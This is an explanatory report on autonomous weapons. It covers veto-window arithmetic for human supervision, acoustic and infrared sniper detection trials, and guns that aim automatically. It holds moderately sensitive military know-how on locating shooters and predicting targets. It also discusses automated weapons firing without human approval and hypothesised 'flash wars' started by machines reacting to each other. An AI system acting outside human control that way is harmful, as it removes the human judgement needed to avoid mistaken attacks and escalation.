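# Sub-second sensing and automatic fire in autonomous weapons: military value and risks

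## The time available in a fast engagement

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most of those in service defend a ship, a base or a vehicle against something already flying towards it. Armed forces buy them because the threat often arrives before a crew could respond by hand. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the first automatic air defence to the Second World War and counts at least 89 countries with such defences in their arsenals. Related devices detect the sound or flash of a gunshot and automatically turn a camera or a gun towards the shooter, which engineers call slew-to-cue. If the machine also fires back without a human command for each shot, this is called automatic counter-fire.

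Supporters argue that such speed wins fights, while critics argue that it causes mistaken attacks, widens conflicts and leaves people only nominally in charge. How far either side is right depends a good deal on how many seconds are available to divide between the machine and the person, a number that can be calculated.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the sequence from detecting a target to firing on it and observing the result. Military writers divide it in different ways. *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a reference guide for soldiers from The Lightning Press, lists six steps, colloquially called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For fast defensive fire, it helps to divide the middle of the sequence more finely: detect, locate, identify, decide, aim, fire, assess.

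Suppose a missile is heading for a warship. The ship's radar picks up an echo from a new object (detect). A few more echoes give its distance, direction and speed, which together make a track (locate). A person or a computer must then determine whether the track is a hostile missile, a friendly aircraft or an airliner (identify), and whether to shoot (decide). A computer predicts where an interceptor can meet the missile and points the launcher there (aim). The ship launches the interceptor, which flies toward that point (fire). Then the crew or the radar checks whether the missile is still coming (assess). If it is, and time remains, the ship fires again. Atkinson and Kress, in *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, call this tactic shoot-look-shoot and apply it to long-range threats, which may give the defender several chances.

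Machines speed up some of these steps much more than others. Detecting, locating and aiming are measurement and arithmetic, which computers do far faster than people. Firing depends mostly on mechanical movement and the interceptor's flight, which software cannot speed up. Machines identify targets and decide whether to fire faster by replacing a hard question with an easier one. According to SIPRI, the control program of the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that ships carry as a last defence, checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls within preset limits. These checks do not establish whose object it is. Identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query and coded reply by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, can help, but SIPRI notes that it can positively identify only friends and that few close-in weapons have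 it. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, or a friend with a faulty transponder.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is there, where it is and how it moves. It can add to latency, the delay between an event and the system's response, when one sensor is slower than the rest. A microphone 300 m from a rifle picks up the bang almost a second after a camera could detect the flash. A system that needs both signals before it reacts has to wait for the sound, but it should react to fewer false alarms. Published latencies vary widely with the system's job. SIPRI gives six seconds from detection to launch for Rapier, a British air-defence missile, and under a millisecond for one German system that protects vehicles.

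### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and fires without human input. SIPRI takes these categories from the campaign group Human Rights Watch. It identified 154 military systems with automated targeting functions. In 50, an operator decides with advice from the software. Another 49 could engage without an operator's direct involvement, mostly to protect ships, ground installations or vehicles against projectiles. Crews generally supervise these and use the automatic mode only when a person would be too slow.

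The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, has a mode for each of the three positions. Its manufacturer said that every current user had set it to require human approval.

Terms for human control are used inconsistently. *Warfare* (2026) treats "semi-autonomous" as another name for on-the-loop weapons. The US Defense Department's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes as the most commonly cited definition. Under that definition, a supervised gun that needs no approval to fire would count as autonomous. *Principles into Practice* describes a pilot who judges a radar track hostile and releases a missile, which then finds the aircraft with its own radar. Whether the pilot is in the loop depends on whether the loop includes the launch decision or only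 the missile's final flight. Contributors to the defence outlet War on the Rocks suggest dropping the "loop" language because they think it falsely implies continuous human oversight.

*Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sets out five levels of control. At the fourth, the program selects a target and "a human has restricted time to veto". Whether that person can do anything depends on how restricted the time is, so the description is more useful with a figure attached.

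### The time budget

The speeds and distances here are round numbers chosen for illustration. At 300 m/s, a rocket fired from 100 m away arrives in 0.33 s. A missile that a ship's radar first detects at 25 km arrives in about 83 s at 300 m/s, or about 28 s at 900 m/s.

Only part of that time is available for thought. The supervisor's share begins when the machine raises the alert, after it has detected the threat and established a track. It ends at the last moment for effective fire, which comes before the threat's arrival by the time needed to aim and the time the interceptor spends in flight. What lies between is the veto window:

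*veto window = arrival time − (detection time + aiming time + interceptor's flight time)*

Strictly, arrival time should run to the closest point at which a hit still protects the ship, because debris from a missile destroyed alongside can still strike it. We assume that this point is 2 km from the ship, and that detection takes 6 s, aiming 4 s and the interceptor's flight to that point 4 s, for a total of 14 s. For the rocket, we assume that the closest useful point is 10 m from the vehicle and that the defence needs a tenth of a second in total.

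| Illustrative threat | Time to closest useful point | Time the defence needs | Veto window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, first seen at 25 km | 76.7 s | 14 s | about 63 s |
| Missile at 900 m/s, first seen at 25 km | 25.6 s | 14 s | about 12 s |
| Missile at 900 m/s, first seen at 15 km | 14.4 s | 14 s | 0.4 s |
| Rocket at 300 m/s, from 100 m | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts its arrival time to a third but the veto window to less than a fifth, because the 14 s stays the same. Detecting the fast missile 10 km closer leaves almost no window.

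Pressing a button at an expected signal takes a fraction of a second, but understanding a situation takes longer. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a brief from the US advocacy group ARI, Jacqueline Viteznik estimates that a person needs at least roughly three seconds, and that understanding keeps improving up to about seven. She draws those figures largely from studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars, not from measurements of weapon crews. If three seconds is right, the ship in the example must detect the slow missile by the time it is about 7 km away and the fast one by about 17 km, and the rocket would have to be fired from more than 900 m away.

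The formula gives the most time a supervisor could have, and the actual time may be much shorter. If a supervised weapon fires as soon as it has aimed, the supervisor has only the four seconds of aiming, even against the slow missile. Designers can add a delay before firing, but the missile is then intercepted closer to the ship, and a supervisor who uses all 63 s leaves no time for a second shot. The supervisor also has less time per missile when several arrive at once. If four fast ones arrive together and one person judges them in turn, the 12 s allows three seconds for each.

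Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, work through a longer-range case. Radar detects a missile at 56 km, the defence needs 10 s to launch, and the interceptor flies at Mach 1, the speed of sound. If the attacking missile also flies at Mach 1, the two meet about 26 km out. If it flies at Mach 3, they meet about 11 km out. After a miss at 26 km, the slower missile needs another 76 s to arrive, so the defender has time to check the result before firing again. After a miss at 11 km, the faster missile arrives in 11 s, and a second 10 s launch delay would use nearly all of that time.

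A faster interceptor sometimes helps more than a faster reaction. By the same arithmetic, eliminating the 10 s delay would move the Mach 1 meeting point outwards by less than 2 km, whereas a Mach 3 interceptor moves it outwards by 13 km. Reaction time matters most when the defender detects the threat late, and missile designers try to delay detection with missiles that fly below the radar's horizon and have shapes and coatings that weaken the echo. Defenders can change the radar to detect missiles earlier, but the changes needed are so large that automating a decision must look easier. Boord and Hoffman calculate that doubling the horizon distance against a low flyer takes a radar four times as high, and that doubling detection range against a given target takes 16 times the power.

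### Three timescales

A defence against a rocket fired from across the street must respond in well under a second, which is too fast for a person to take part, however the controls are designed. Active protection systems can react this quickly. Feickert's (2016) report for the US Congress, *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, describes them as equipment on combat vehicles that automatically acquires, tracks and responds to threats such as rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. SIPRI, citing Feickert, estimates that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it came from at least 400 m away, while one with a reaction time of half a millisecond could stop a missile fired from within 10 m. (At 300 m/s a missile covers 90 m in 300 milliseconds, so the 400 m figure must depend on more than reaction time.)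 The crew can switch such a system off or override it, but not in time to affect a rocket already in the air, so in practice whoever activates it has decided about every later rocket in advance.

Air defence against missiles and aircraft takes place over seconds to minutes. A person can act in that time, sometimes comfortably and sometimes barely, so arguments about human approval, veto and attention matter here. They matter much less for active protection. Even Viteznik, who wants a mandatory pause before many machine-recommended attacks, exempts defences against incoming projectiles because physics limits the time they have to respond.

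Much recent controversy concerns a slower activity, in which AI software helps staff choose targets over minutes or hours. In the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with help from Palantir's Maven Smart System, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. People still made the decision to fire, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026). A commentary in War on the Rocks calculates that this pace left roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision, a figure that assumes staff made the decisions one after another. Commanders largely chose this pace and were not reacting to a missile seconds from impact. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, caution that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and Maven's record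 is weak evidence about a gun that fires by itself.

### Two claims about speed

Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes both the benefits and the dangers of speed. Machines process information faster than people and can coordinate rapid responses, which gives the forces that use them an edge. But this advantage also encourages what he calls "an arms race in speed", in which countries push people further out of the loop to act before their rivals do. The most extreme concern is a flash war, a hypothesised conflict that automated systems start or widen by reacting to each other before people can intervene.

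The claim that sub-second automatic fire gives a military advantage combines two claims. The first is that it helps protect vehicles from rockets. This follows almost directly from the rocket's flight time, since a defence that takes longer than a third of a second is useless against a rocket fired from 100 m. The second is that the side that shoots back fastest wins the firefight. This is much less obvious, since quick fire at the wrong spot achieves little. The claim that such weapons are dangerous also covers several risks: mistaken engagements, including fratricide (mistakenly attacking one's own or allied forces); escalation (an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope); and the loss of human control. A weapon could cause any one of these without the others.

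Different evidence bears on each part. Field trials can measure how fast and how accurately a sensor finds a shooter or a turret turns, but only under conditions the testers chose and without an opponent trying to defeat the equipment. Experiments on people can measure the shortest usable veto window. They can also measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, but volunteers at a screen may not react as a frightened crew would. Combat records come closest to showing an advantage, but most reach the public through armies and manufacturers, and they seldom show what would have happened without the system. An accident investigation can reconstruct one mistaken engagement almost second by second without establishing how common such mistakes are.

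Escalation between automated forces is the hardest part to study because nobody has documented a war that began that way. Theory can show that such escalation is possible if certain assumptions hold. Trading crashes and war games can test some of those assumptions indirectly, but only as far as markets and players resemble armed forces in a crisis. Laws and directives record what governments have promised about human control, which may differ from the control a supervisor can exercise with 12 seconds to deal with four missiles.

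## Field trials of gunfire and sniper detection

In Iraq in 2003, the crew of a noisy Humvee often learned they were under fire only when a bullet hit one of them. Troops who knew they were under fire could not always find the shooter. Pauli, Seisler and colleagues, in *Infrared Detection and Geolocation of Gunfire and Ordnance Events*, report that US Marines in 2004 faced repeated sniper attacks and had no means of locating the source. Gunfire detectors perform the first two steps of an engagement, detecting the shot and locating its source, and people do the rest unless someone connects the detector to a gun.

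Trials since the 1990s show that gunfire detectors can give the direction of a rifle shot to within a few degrees, usually a second or two after it. Distance is harder to measure, and in one trial the sensors could not locate any shots from a moving vehicle.

### The three signals of a shot

A rifle shot gives off a flash and usually two sounds. Hot gas leaving the barrel produces the muzzle flash, which an infrared camera can detect, and the muzzle blast, a bang that spreads in all directions at the speed of sound (about 343 m/s in mild weather). A bullet that flies faster than sound also trails a shock wave, which people near its path hear as a sharp crack.

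The shock wave is a cone with the bullet at its tip. In one second the bullet moves *v* metres, while the sound it made at the start of that second spreads only *c* metres. The angle between the cone's surface and the bullet's path, called the Mach angle, follows from those two distances:

*sin(Mach angle) = c / v*

At 700 m/s the angle is about 29°, and at 900 m/s about 22°. A bullet slower than sound produces no cone, because *c/v* is greater than 1.

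People can misjudge where the shooter is from the bullet's crack, because the crack travels at right angles to the surface of the shock-wave cone. To someone just beside the path of a 700 m/s bullet, it seems to come from about 61° away from the shooter. The muzzle blast comes straight from the gun if nothing is in the way.

These signals arrive at different times. If a sniper fires from 600 m and the bullet averages 700 m/s, the flash reaches a camera almost instantly, the bullet arrives after about 0.9 s and the muzzle blast after about 1.7 s. Microphones therefore cannot warn the target of a first shot. A camera can, but computer processing takes up part of the 0.9 s, and the rest leaves a person little chance to do anything useful. Against a single rifleman, a detector is mostly useful for finding him before he fires again.

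### From arrival times to a bearing

Microphones find direction by comparing when the same sound reaches each of them. Suppose two microphones stand 1 m apart and one picks up the bang 1.46 milliseconds after the other. In that time sound travels half a metre, so the source must lie at an angle where the path to the second microphone is half a metre longer:

*cos(angle) = c × delay / spacing*

Here the cosine is 0.5, so the angle from the line through the two microphones is 60°. That leaves a cone of possible directions around the line. Four microphones that are not all in one plane are enough to determine a single direction, and extra ones reduce the error.

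The smaller the array, the more precisely it must measure time. If a recorder takes 10,000 samples a second, sound travels 3.4 cm between samples. A timing error of one sample then shifts the bearing of a sound from the side by about 2° if the microphones are 1 m apart, and by about 20° if they are 10 cm apart. Engineers can reduce this error by interpolating between samples or recording faster. *SAIC SENTINEL acoustic counter-sniper system* (Stoughton, 1997) describes a prototype from the defence contractor SAIC that took 100,000 samples a second from 16 microphones in two arrays.

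A newer sensor avoids the spacing problem by measuring the movement of the air as well as its pressure. As Solomon, Wang and Häge (2015) explain in *Battlefield Acoustic Sensing, Multimodal Sensing, and Networked Sensing*, two tiny platinum strips sit side by side at 220 °C, and air flowing across them cools the first one it reaches more than the second. The resulting difference in their electrical resistance indicates the speed and direction of the flow. Strips facing in different directions can give a bearing from a single point.

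### From a bearing to a distance

A single array can estimate range from the delay between the crack and the bang. If the bullet passes close to the sensor, the crack arrives at about the same time as the bullet, *R/v* seconds after the shot, where *R* is the range and *v* the bullet's average speed. The bang arrives after *R/c* seconds. The delay between them is therefore *R/c − R/v*, which rearranges to:

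*R = delay / (1/c − 1/v)*

With *c* at 343 m/s, *v* at 700 m/s and a delay of 0.6 s, the shooter is about 404 m away. The sensor measures the delay but has to assume the bullet's speed. The table shows how the distance estimate is affected if the computer assumes 700 m/s and the actual speed is different.

| Bullet's true average speed | True range for a 0.6 s delay | Error in the 404 m estimate |
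|---|---|---|
| 600 m/s | 480 m | 77 m too short |
| 700 m/s | 404 m | none |
| 800 m/s | 360 m | 43 m too long |
| 900 m/s | 333 m | 71 m too long |

Errors of this size are realistic, because rifles differ and every bullet slows down in flight. *Autonomous UAV-Based Mapping of Large-Scale Urban Firefights* (Snarski, Scheibner and colleagues, 2006) describes a test in which AK-47 bullets averaged 714 m/s and M16 bullets 958 m/s. At those speeds, a 0.6 s delay would mean an AK-47 was 396 m away but an M16 was 321 m away. This is one reason designers try to identify the weapon from its sound. SENTINEL, for example, estimated the calibre and muzzle velocity along with the range.

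The formula also assumes a near miss. If the bullet passes 20 m to one side, the crack takes an extra 0.05 s to reach the sensor. That shortens the delay and makes the shooter seem about 34 m closer than he is, unless the computer estimates the miss distance and corrects for it.

A system with both a camera and a microphone can find the range without knowing the bullet's speed. It times the gap between flash and bang, as people do with lightning, and the range is the speed of sound multiplied by that delay. Pauli and colleagues use this method, but only for single shots whose sound arrives before the next shot is fired. From 400 m the bang takes 1.2 s to arrive, during which an AK-47 on automatic can fire about another dozen rounds, so the computer has to work out which bang belongs to which flash.

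### Boomerang and its predecessors

In May 1996 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a comparative test of six acoustic prototypes, five American and one Israeli, in a mock town at the Marine base Camp Pendleton. The testers chose firing positions that would produce strong echoes and awkward shot angles and provoke false alarms (Carapezza, Law and Csanadi, 1997, *DARPA counter-sniper program*). These varied conditions make the test better than one on a shooting range, where the sound has a clear path and everyone knows that the next loud noise will be a gunshot.

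According to Stoughton, SENTINEL's typical error is 1° to 2° in bearing and 2% to 10% in range, and the system displays a result within three seconds. BBN, another American contractor, was developing fixed, vehicle-mounted and wearable detectors at about the same time.

Such prototypes became army equipment during the Iraq war. US forces began using a limited number of French Pilar detectors in 2003, while DARPA asked for an American system that need not be perfect. It had to give the shooter's direction to within 15° in under one second, for shots from 50 to 150 m that missed by 1 to 30 m, and work on a vehicle travelling at 60 mph. BBN built the first prototype of its system, Boomerang, in 65 days. By March 2005 about 50 Humvees in Iraq carried it, according to Machine Design's *Acoustics help troops pinpoint snipers* (2005). At 150 m, an error of 15° amounts to about 40 m to either side,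 so a crew would know which way to look but could seldom identify the window the shot came from.

The manufacturer, Raytheon BBN, claims much better accuracy for later versions. It gives errors below 2.5° in bearing and 10% in range for the vehicle-mounted Boomerang III, and 7.5° and 20% for the Warrior-X, which a soldier wears. The Warrior-X is presumably less accurate because it is smaller, as expected from the timing arithmetic.

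According to Defense Industry Daily's *Sniping at US Forces Beginning to Boomerang*, Boomerang reports a shot in under two seconds from up to a quarter of a mile (about 400 m) away. For vehicle speeds below 50 mph, the article gives rates of fewer than one missed shot in 500 and fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 hours. These figures are impressive but would take a lot of testing to check. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without one, or four months of continuous operation. The same confidence about missed shots takes about 1,500 rounds without a miss.

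Claims about response time also need a starting point. The muzzle blast takes 1.2 s to travel 400 m, so an acoustic system that needs the blast cannot report a shot from that distance within a second of the trigger pull, only within a second of the sound's arrival. The difference hardly matters to a soldier reading a display, but a designer who wants a gun to fire back in under a second has to count from the trigger pull.

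### Robots and REDOWL's 94%

By 2001 the Army Research Laboratory had a robot with microphones that automatically turned its cameras towards a sudden noise, whether a sniper's shot or a slamming door. This was an early case of slew-to-cue. *Collaborative robot sniper detection demonstration in an urban environment* (Martin and Young, 2004) describes how a team from the laboratory linked soldiers, robots and unattended ground sensors in one network at Fort Benning, Georgia, in August 2003. The demonstration showed that the parts could share data and a digital map, which is easier to achieve than reliable detection in combat.

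The best-known robot of this kind is REDOWL, short for Robot Enhanced Detection Outpost with Lasers. Boston University, the robot maker iRobot and two smaller companies built it, funded mainly by the Army Research Laboratory. They mounted microphones, cameras, a thermal imager and a laser rangefinder on iRobot's PackBot, a tracked robot that one soldier can carry. At a trade show, REDOWL turned at once towards a simulated gunshot.

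Accounts of REDOWL nearly always mention that it located 94% of shots. The figure dates to October 2005, when iRobot and the university publicly unveiled the project, as SpaceWar's *Advanced Sniper Detection System For iRobot PackBot Unveiled* (2005) reported. The test used more than 150 rounds fired from 9 mm pistols, M16s and AK-47s at a rifle and trapshooting range, from over 100 m away. The journalist McHale and Electronic Design's *They Only Get One Shot* (2006) both repeated the figure without citing a test report, and the latter changed "over 100 meters" to 100 m. A news story reposted by Legit Reviews' *IRobot's Battlefield robot can detect military snipers* attributes the figure to the developers.

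The 94% is therefore an unverified claim by the robot's builders. Sample size is a minor problem, since 150 rounds give a statistical uncertainty range of only about 89% to 97%. What counted as locating a shot matters far more. A robot that points within 15° of a rifle at 100 m could be 27 m off, and a tester could reasonably score that as a success or a failure. The figure also leaves out false alarms, and a shooting range has few of the echoes that REDOWL's designers meant it to handle.

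Berdik writes in *Robots get real* (2006) that REDOWL could locate gunfire "in milliseconds". Sound takes about 290 milliseconds to travel 100 m, so this can only describe the processing after the sound arrives. Berdik also reports that soldiers would first try the robot in simulated combat that autumn, a year after the 94% figure began to circulate. *Biomimetic smart sensors for autonomous robotic behavior I* (Deligeorges, Xue and colleagues, 2009) calls a gunfire sensor on the same type of robot "highly effective" amid complicated echoes, but this is again a developer's assessment.

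### Engines, movement and echoes

Solomon and colleagues give a more useful account of performance because they report three live-fire trials of the air-movement sensor, including the failures. In the first, at a mock mountain village in New Mexico, shooters fired from about 500 m away. The sensor detected every round without a false alarm, and the average bearing error was 1.6° for one calibre and 0.9° for the other. On several occasions, however, it failed to record anything, which the team traced to corrupted driver software.

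In the second trial, German researchers fired 30 to 50 rounds from a sniper rifle past three sensors. The average errors in locating the three firing points were 4, 19 and 12 m. The researchers assumed they knew the bullet's speed, which a soldier under fire would not know. Some sensors also lost satellite positioning, and the three sensors' clocks drifted out of sync.

The third trial, at Yuma in Arizona in June 2014, tested detection from a vehicle. With the engine off, the systems located an average of 47% of shots correctly, and the rate dropped sharply beyond 300 m, possibly because the wind had picked up. With the engine on, the vehicle-mounted sensors located 27% correctly. When the vehicle drove at 20 mph, they never detected both the crack and the bang of the same shot, so they produced no locations.

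Bearing estimates at Yuma were more accurate than range estimates. The bearing error stayed within about 4°, and part of it probably came from a slight error in setting a sensor's orientation, which a careful crew could correct. The average range error was about 10% for two of the weapons but 76% for another. The software had severe trouble with the loudest weapon because it often misclassified the muzzle blast as a shock wave. Echoes from the ground, the targets or the vehicle sometimes made one shot look like several.

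These results show how much worse a detector can perform near a running engine than in a quiet field. They do not refute the claims for Boomerang, which is a different product with different microphones. Anyone who quotes a detection rate should also say whether the vehicle was moving, and whether "detected" means that the system registered a shot or located the shooter.

In cities, a building may block the direct path, so that the muzzle blast reaches the sensor only after bouncing off another wall. The bearing then points at that wall, and the estimated range is too long. With a 700 m/s bullet, every extra metre the blast travels adds about 2 m to the estimate, so a 50 m detour puts the shooter almost 100 m too far away. Vanderbilt University's *Countersniper System* describes this sensitivity to echoes as the main weakness of stand-alone acoustic detectors, because they have only a few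 readings and one corrupted reading matters a great deal.

### Spreading out the sensors

Vanderbilt scattered many cheap microphones around the area. A computer looks for a shooter's position that would explain most of the arrival times. The direct sounds reaching the sensors all fit the same position, whereas echoes tend to fit different ones, so the computer can discard the echoes. In trials in realistic urban settings at US Army facilities, 60 sensors in an area of 50 by 100 m located shooters in three dimensions in under two seconds, to within 1 m on average, which was accurate enough to pick out a window. The team also demonstrated the system at Fort Benning in 2004 against four people firing almost simultaneously.

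Sixty sensors in half a hectare may suit a base or an embassy, but a patrol cannot lay them out in every street, so the team built a wearable version with four microphones per soldier. Volgyesi (2007) reports that in an independent evaluation at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center, the system measured the bullet's path with a precision of 1° and identified the calibre with more than 95% accuracy. It also identified the weapon almost every time for four of the six guns. In the team's example of a 100 m shot, six of the ten sensors could each locate the shooter on their own.

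Networking small sensors improves their results. Akos Lédeczi, who leads the Vanderbilt work, said that two or more helmet-mounted sensors could locate a shooter up to 300 yards away to within one degree in less than a second, according to Defense One's *Soldiers gain combat edge with smart helmets* (2009). Another team wrote software to combine reports from whatever acoustic detectors a military unit already carries, and after its first year reported an improvement of more than 50% over a single sensor. The 50% figure could mean smaller errors or more shots located, so it is hard to compare with the Vanderbilt figures.

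Networked sensors need known positions and synchronised clocks. A clock error of 10 milliseconds shifts the apparent distance to a sound by 3.4 m. The German trial, with its lost satellite signals and unsynchronised clocks, shows how easily positioning and timing can fail, even when researchers set up the sensors themselves.

### Combining sound with infrared

Infrared cameras avoid the echoes and slow travel of sound. The VIPER programme, begun in 1996, fired more than 15,000 rounds in front of such cameras. Pauli and colleagues report that VIPER could detect every type of small arm at and beyond the weapon's maximum effective range. They were a naval laboratory reporting on its own technology, but their sample was a hundred times the size of REDOWL's.

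The camera needs a line of sight and can mistake other flashes for gunfire, especially sunlight glinting off glass or metal. A filter that blocks more sunlight reduces these false alarms but also shortens the detection range. The developers accepted the shorter range for towns, where buildings limit the view anyway. They designed the system for a stationary vehicle and expected false alarms to become a serious problem at high speed among nearby objects.

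Snarski and colleagues tested cameras and microphones together in a much more crowded scene. They wanted to know whether a drone could map a large urban firefight, but they put the sensors on a parked Humvee and placed the shooters at different heights to imitate a view from above. Two AK-47s, two M16s, a pistol, a mortar and a model rocket fired 77 rounds within five to seven seconds. The team added spinning tin plates and mirrors to make detection harder for the camera, and steel and concrete surfaces to create echoes.

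In a typical run at 200 m, the infrared system detected 91% of the rounds with no false alarms. It tracked the heat of bullets in flight and traced their paths back, so it could find a gun whose flash was hidden. The acoustic system detected 98%, with a false alarm rate of 2%. It located shots to about 1° at 200 m and 3° at 400 m.

The camera gave a precise sideways position but left the distance along the bullet's path uncertain, and the lens used in that run covered only about 38 by 31 m. The microphones covered a far wider area and could be used to aim the camera. By combining both sensors with a three-dimensional terrain model, the team distinguished shooters 5 m apart along the line of sight and located them to within half a metre at 400 m.

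That is the best accuracy in any of these trials, but conditions were favourable. The sensors were stationary and already faced the shooters, each small arm fired a single calibration shot beforehand, and the team studied movement only in simulation. The team estimated that an operational system would report in less than a minute, which is quick enough for a commander following a battle but far too slow for automatic counter-fire.

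FireFly, which the US Army developed with industry and sent to Afghanistan in May 2012, also combines acoustic and optical sensing to protect small outposts. It distinguishes small arms from heavy machine guns, rockets and mortars. At $45,000, it was cheap enough for the Army to treat a broken unit as disposable. It has a public reputation for accuracy but no public error figure in metres, so it is difficult to compare with the systems above.

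### Quiet weapons and false alarms

A sniper can weaken the signals a detector relies on. A suppressor muffles the muzzle blast and usually hides much of the flash, but it doesn't affect the crack of a supersonic bullet. Subsonic ammunition eliminates that crack but leaves the blast. A detector that can use either sound alone still works if the sniper takes only one of these measures. In *Fixed and wearable acoustic counter-sniper systems for law enforcement*, Knack, Gilbert and colleagues (1999) explain that BBN set out to build such a detector. With only one sound, however, it can't use the delay between crack and blast, which is the simplest way to estimate range.

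A suppressed rifle firing subsonic bullets is very hard to detect with microphones, but an infrared camera that tracks the bullet may still detect the shot. The trial by Snarski and colleagues included pistol bullets at about 300 m/s, below the speed of sound, but the pistol had no suppressor. The Army Research Laboratory has also tried sensors that detect the electric charge on a passing bullet, but they were still experimental after live-fire tests in 2013. Subsonic bullets carry less energy and drop more over a given distance, so a sniper who uses them to avoid detection has a shorter effective range.

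Making a detector less sensitive to quiet weapons can make it more reliable. The US Army's *Shooter-detection 'Boomerangs' helping in Iraq* explains that Boomerang responds only to supersonic rounds, so fireworks cannot set it off. For the same reason, it cannot detect most pistols or subsonic rifle fire. This was probably a sensible tradeoff for troops facing AK-47s in Iraq, but an opponent who learned of the limitation could exploit it.

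The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after the alarm. In 2008 the US Army ordered 8,131 Boomerangs. If all of them ran for ten hours a day, one false alarm per 1,000 hours would mean about 80 a day across the fleet. When the device only announces "shot, six o'clock", each false alarm makes a crew look the wrong way for a few seconds, but the same rate would be intolerable if the device fired a gun.

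### What a location leaves unknown

Even a correct alarm gives an area rather than an exact firing point. At 400 m, Boomerang III's stated errors correspond to an area roughly 35 m wide and 80 m deep, and the Warrior-X's correspond to one of about 105 by 160 m. In a town, either area could contain several homes. A camera that turns to the area can narrow the search if the shooter has not moved.

More accurate detection would not establish who fired. Police, allied soldiers and insurgents in Iraq all carried AK-type rifles, so correctly identifying the weapon may reveal nothing about the person holding it. Snarski and colleagues proposed adding the known positions of friendly forces, which would help prevent fratricide but would not distinguish an insurgent from a homeowner firing at a burglar. A lawful attack requires a judgement about the person and bystanders, and the flash and sound do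 not provide the information needed to make it.

Pauli and colleagues treated this as a practical problem for the Marines. They wanted the camera to turn fast enough to show the sniper still holding his weapon, and the operator to rule out an accidental shot by a friendly soldier. They left it to later trials to determine how much confirmation a crew needs before firing back, and whether the detector makes counter-fire quicker and more reliable.

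## Tests of automatic aiming and return fire

Since the 2000s, engineers have connected gunfire detectors to guns that turn towards the source of a shot, and more recently they have built guns that track drones by camera. Several armies now use such guns, but nearly all the public evidence about their performance comes from the armies and manufacturers. A person almost always still decides whether to fire.

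### From a detection to an aimed gun

Once engineers connect a detector to a gun, a computer has to match detections to targets, predict where each target will be and turn the gun. Then either a person has to approve firing or the software has to apply a rule that permits it.

Matching detections to targets is difficult. If two detectors each report a shot within the same second, at points 30 m apart, they may have located one rifle with some error, or two rifles. If the computer treats two shooters as one and averages the locations, it aims at a point between them, where there may be nobody or a bystander. The computer can also mix up two drones that cross in front of a camera. The gun may then fire at one drone after an operator has approved an attack on the other.

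Turning the gun is simplest when it sits beside the sensor, because it then needs only a direction. A gun on another vehicle needs the shooter's full location, including the range, which detectors measure less accurately than direction. If a detector places a shooter 400 m away with a 10% range error, the location could be off by 40 m. For a second gun aimed across the line of fire from 400 m, that is an error of almost 6°, more than twice the bearing error that Raytheon BBN claims for its vehicle-mounted Boomerang.

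### Prediction and correction

A sniper at a window may stay still for a few seconds, but a drone keeps moving, so the computer has to keep updating its estimate of the drone's position and velocity. It uses the last estimate to predict where the drone will be at the next measurement. When that measurement arrives, the computer moves its position estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the measurement, adjusts the velocity and predicts again. If the prediction is 110 m along a line and the camera measures 112 m, weighting both equally gives a new estimate of 111 m. If the computer gives the measurements too much weight, the gun jitters with every small error, but if it gives them too little, the gun is slow to follow a real turn.

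A gun has to predict its target's position because every measurement is out of date by the time the gun fires. A drone crossing at 20 m/s moves 10 m in half a second, so a gun aimed at its last measured position would miss by 10 m. If the drone flies straight, prediction removes most of that error, and misjudging the drone's speed by 1 m/s causes a miss of only half a metre. But if the drone turns sharply to one side at the start of the half-second, it ends up about 14 m from the predicted point, a larger miss than the 10 m without prediction.

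Real turns are more gradual. If the drone accelerates steadily to one side, its distance from the predicted path is:

*error = ½ × sideways acceleration × delay²*

At an acceleration of 10 m/s², the error is 1.25 m after half a second and about 0.3 m after a quarter of a second. Halving the delay cuts the error to a quarter, so small reductions in latency help even with good prediction. But the delay includes the bullets' flight time, which faster computing cannot shorten.

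Hitting a fast drone with unguided bullets is "fundamentally a prediction problem", according to austereaero in *Ukraine Is Using AI-Controlled Machine Guns to Shoot Down Jet-Powered Drones*. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian air force reserve officer, says in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that the gun fires a burst ahead of the drone, timed so that the drone flies into it. He adds that drones sometimes slow down near the end of an attack to manoeuvre onto the target. The lower speed makes them easier to hit, although the manoeuvring makes their path harder to predict.

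### Guns that turn towards a shooter

US forces used the French detector Pilar in Iraq. Its later companion, Pivot, automatically points a camera at the source of a shot. StrategyPage's *Sniper Detection Systems Smarten Up* (2007) gives Pivot's price as $200,000 and says a machine gun could replace the camera, although "no one wants to go there just yet".

REDOWL was a robot that turned its camera and laser towards gunfire. Some developers suggested replacing the laser with a machine gun, but the US Army was not ready for an armed robot, according to StrategyPage's *Robots Allowed to Point, But Not Shoot* (2007). When testers at a trade show struck pieces of metal to imitate gunshots, the robot promptly aimed at the noise, which illustrates one reason for caution.

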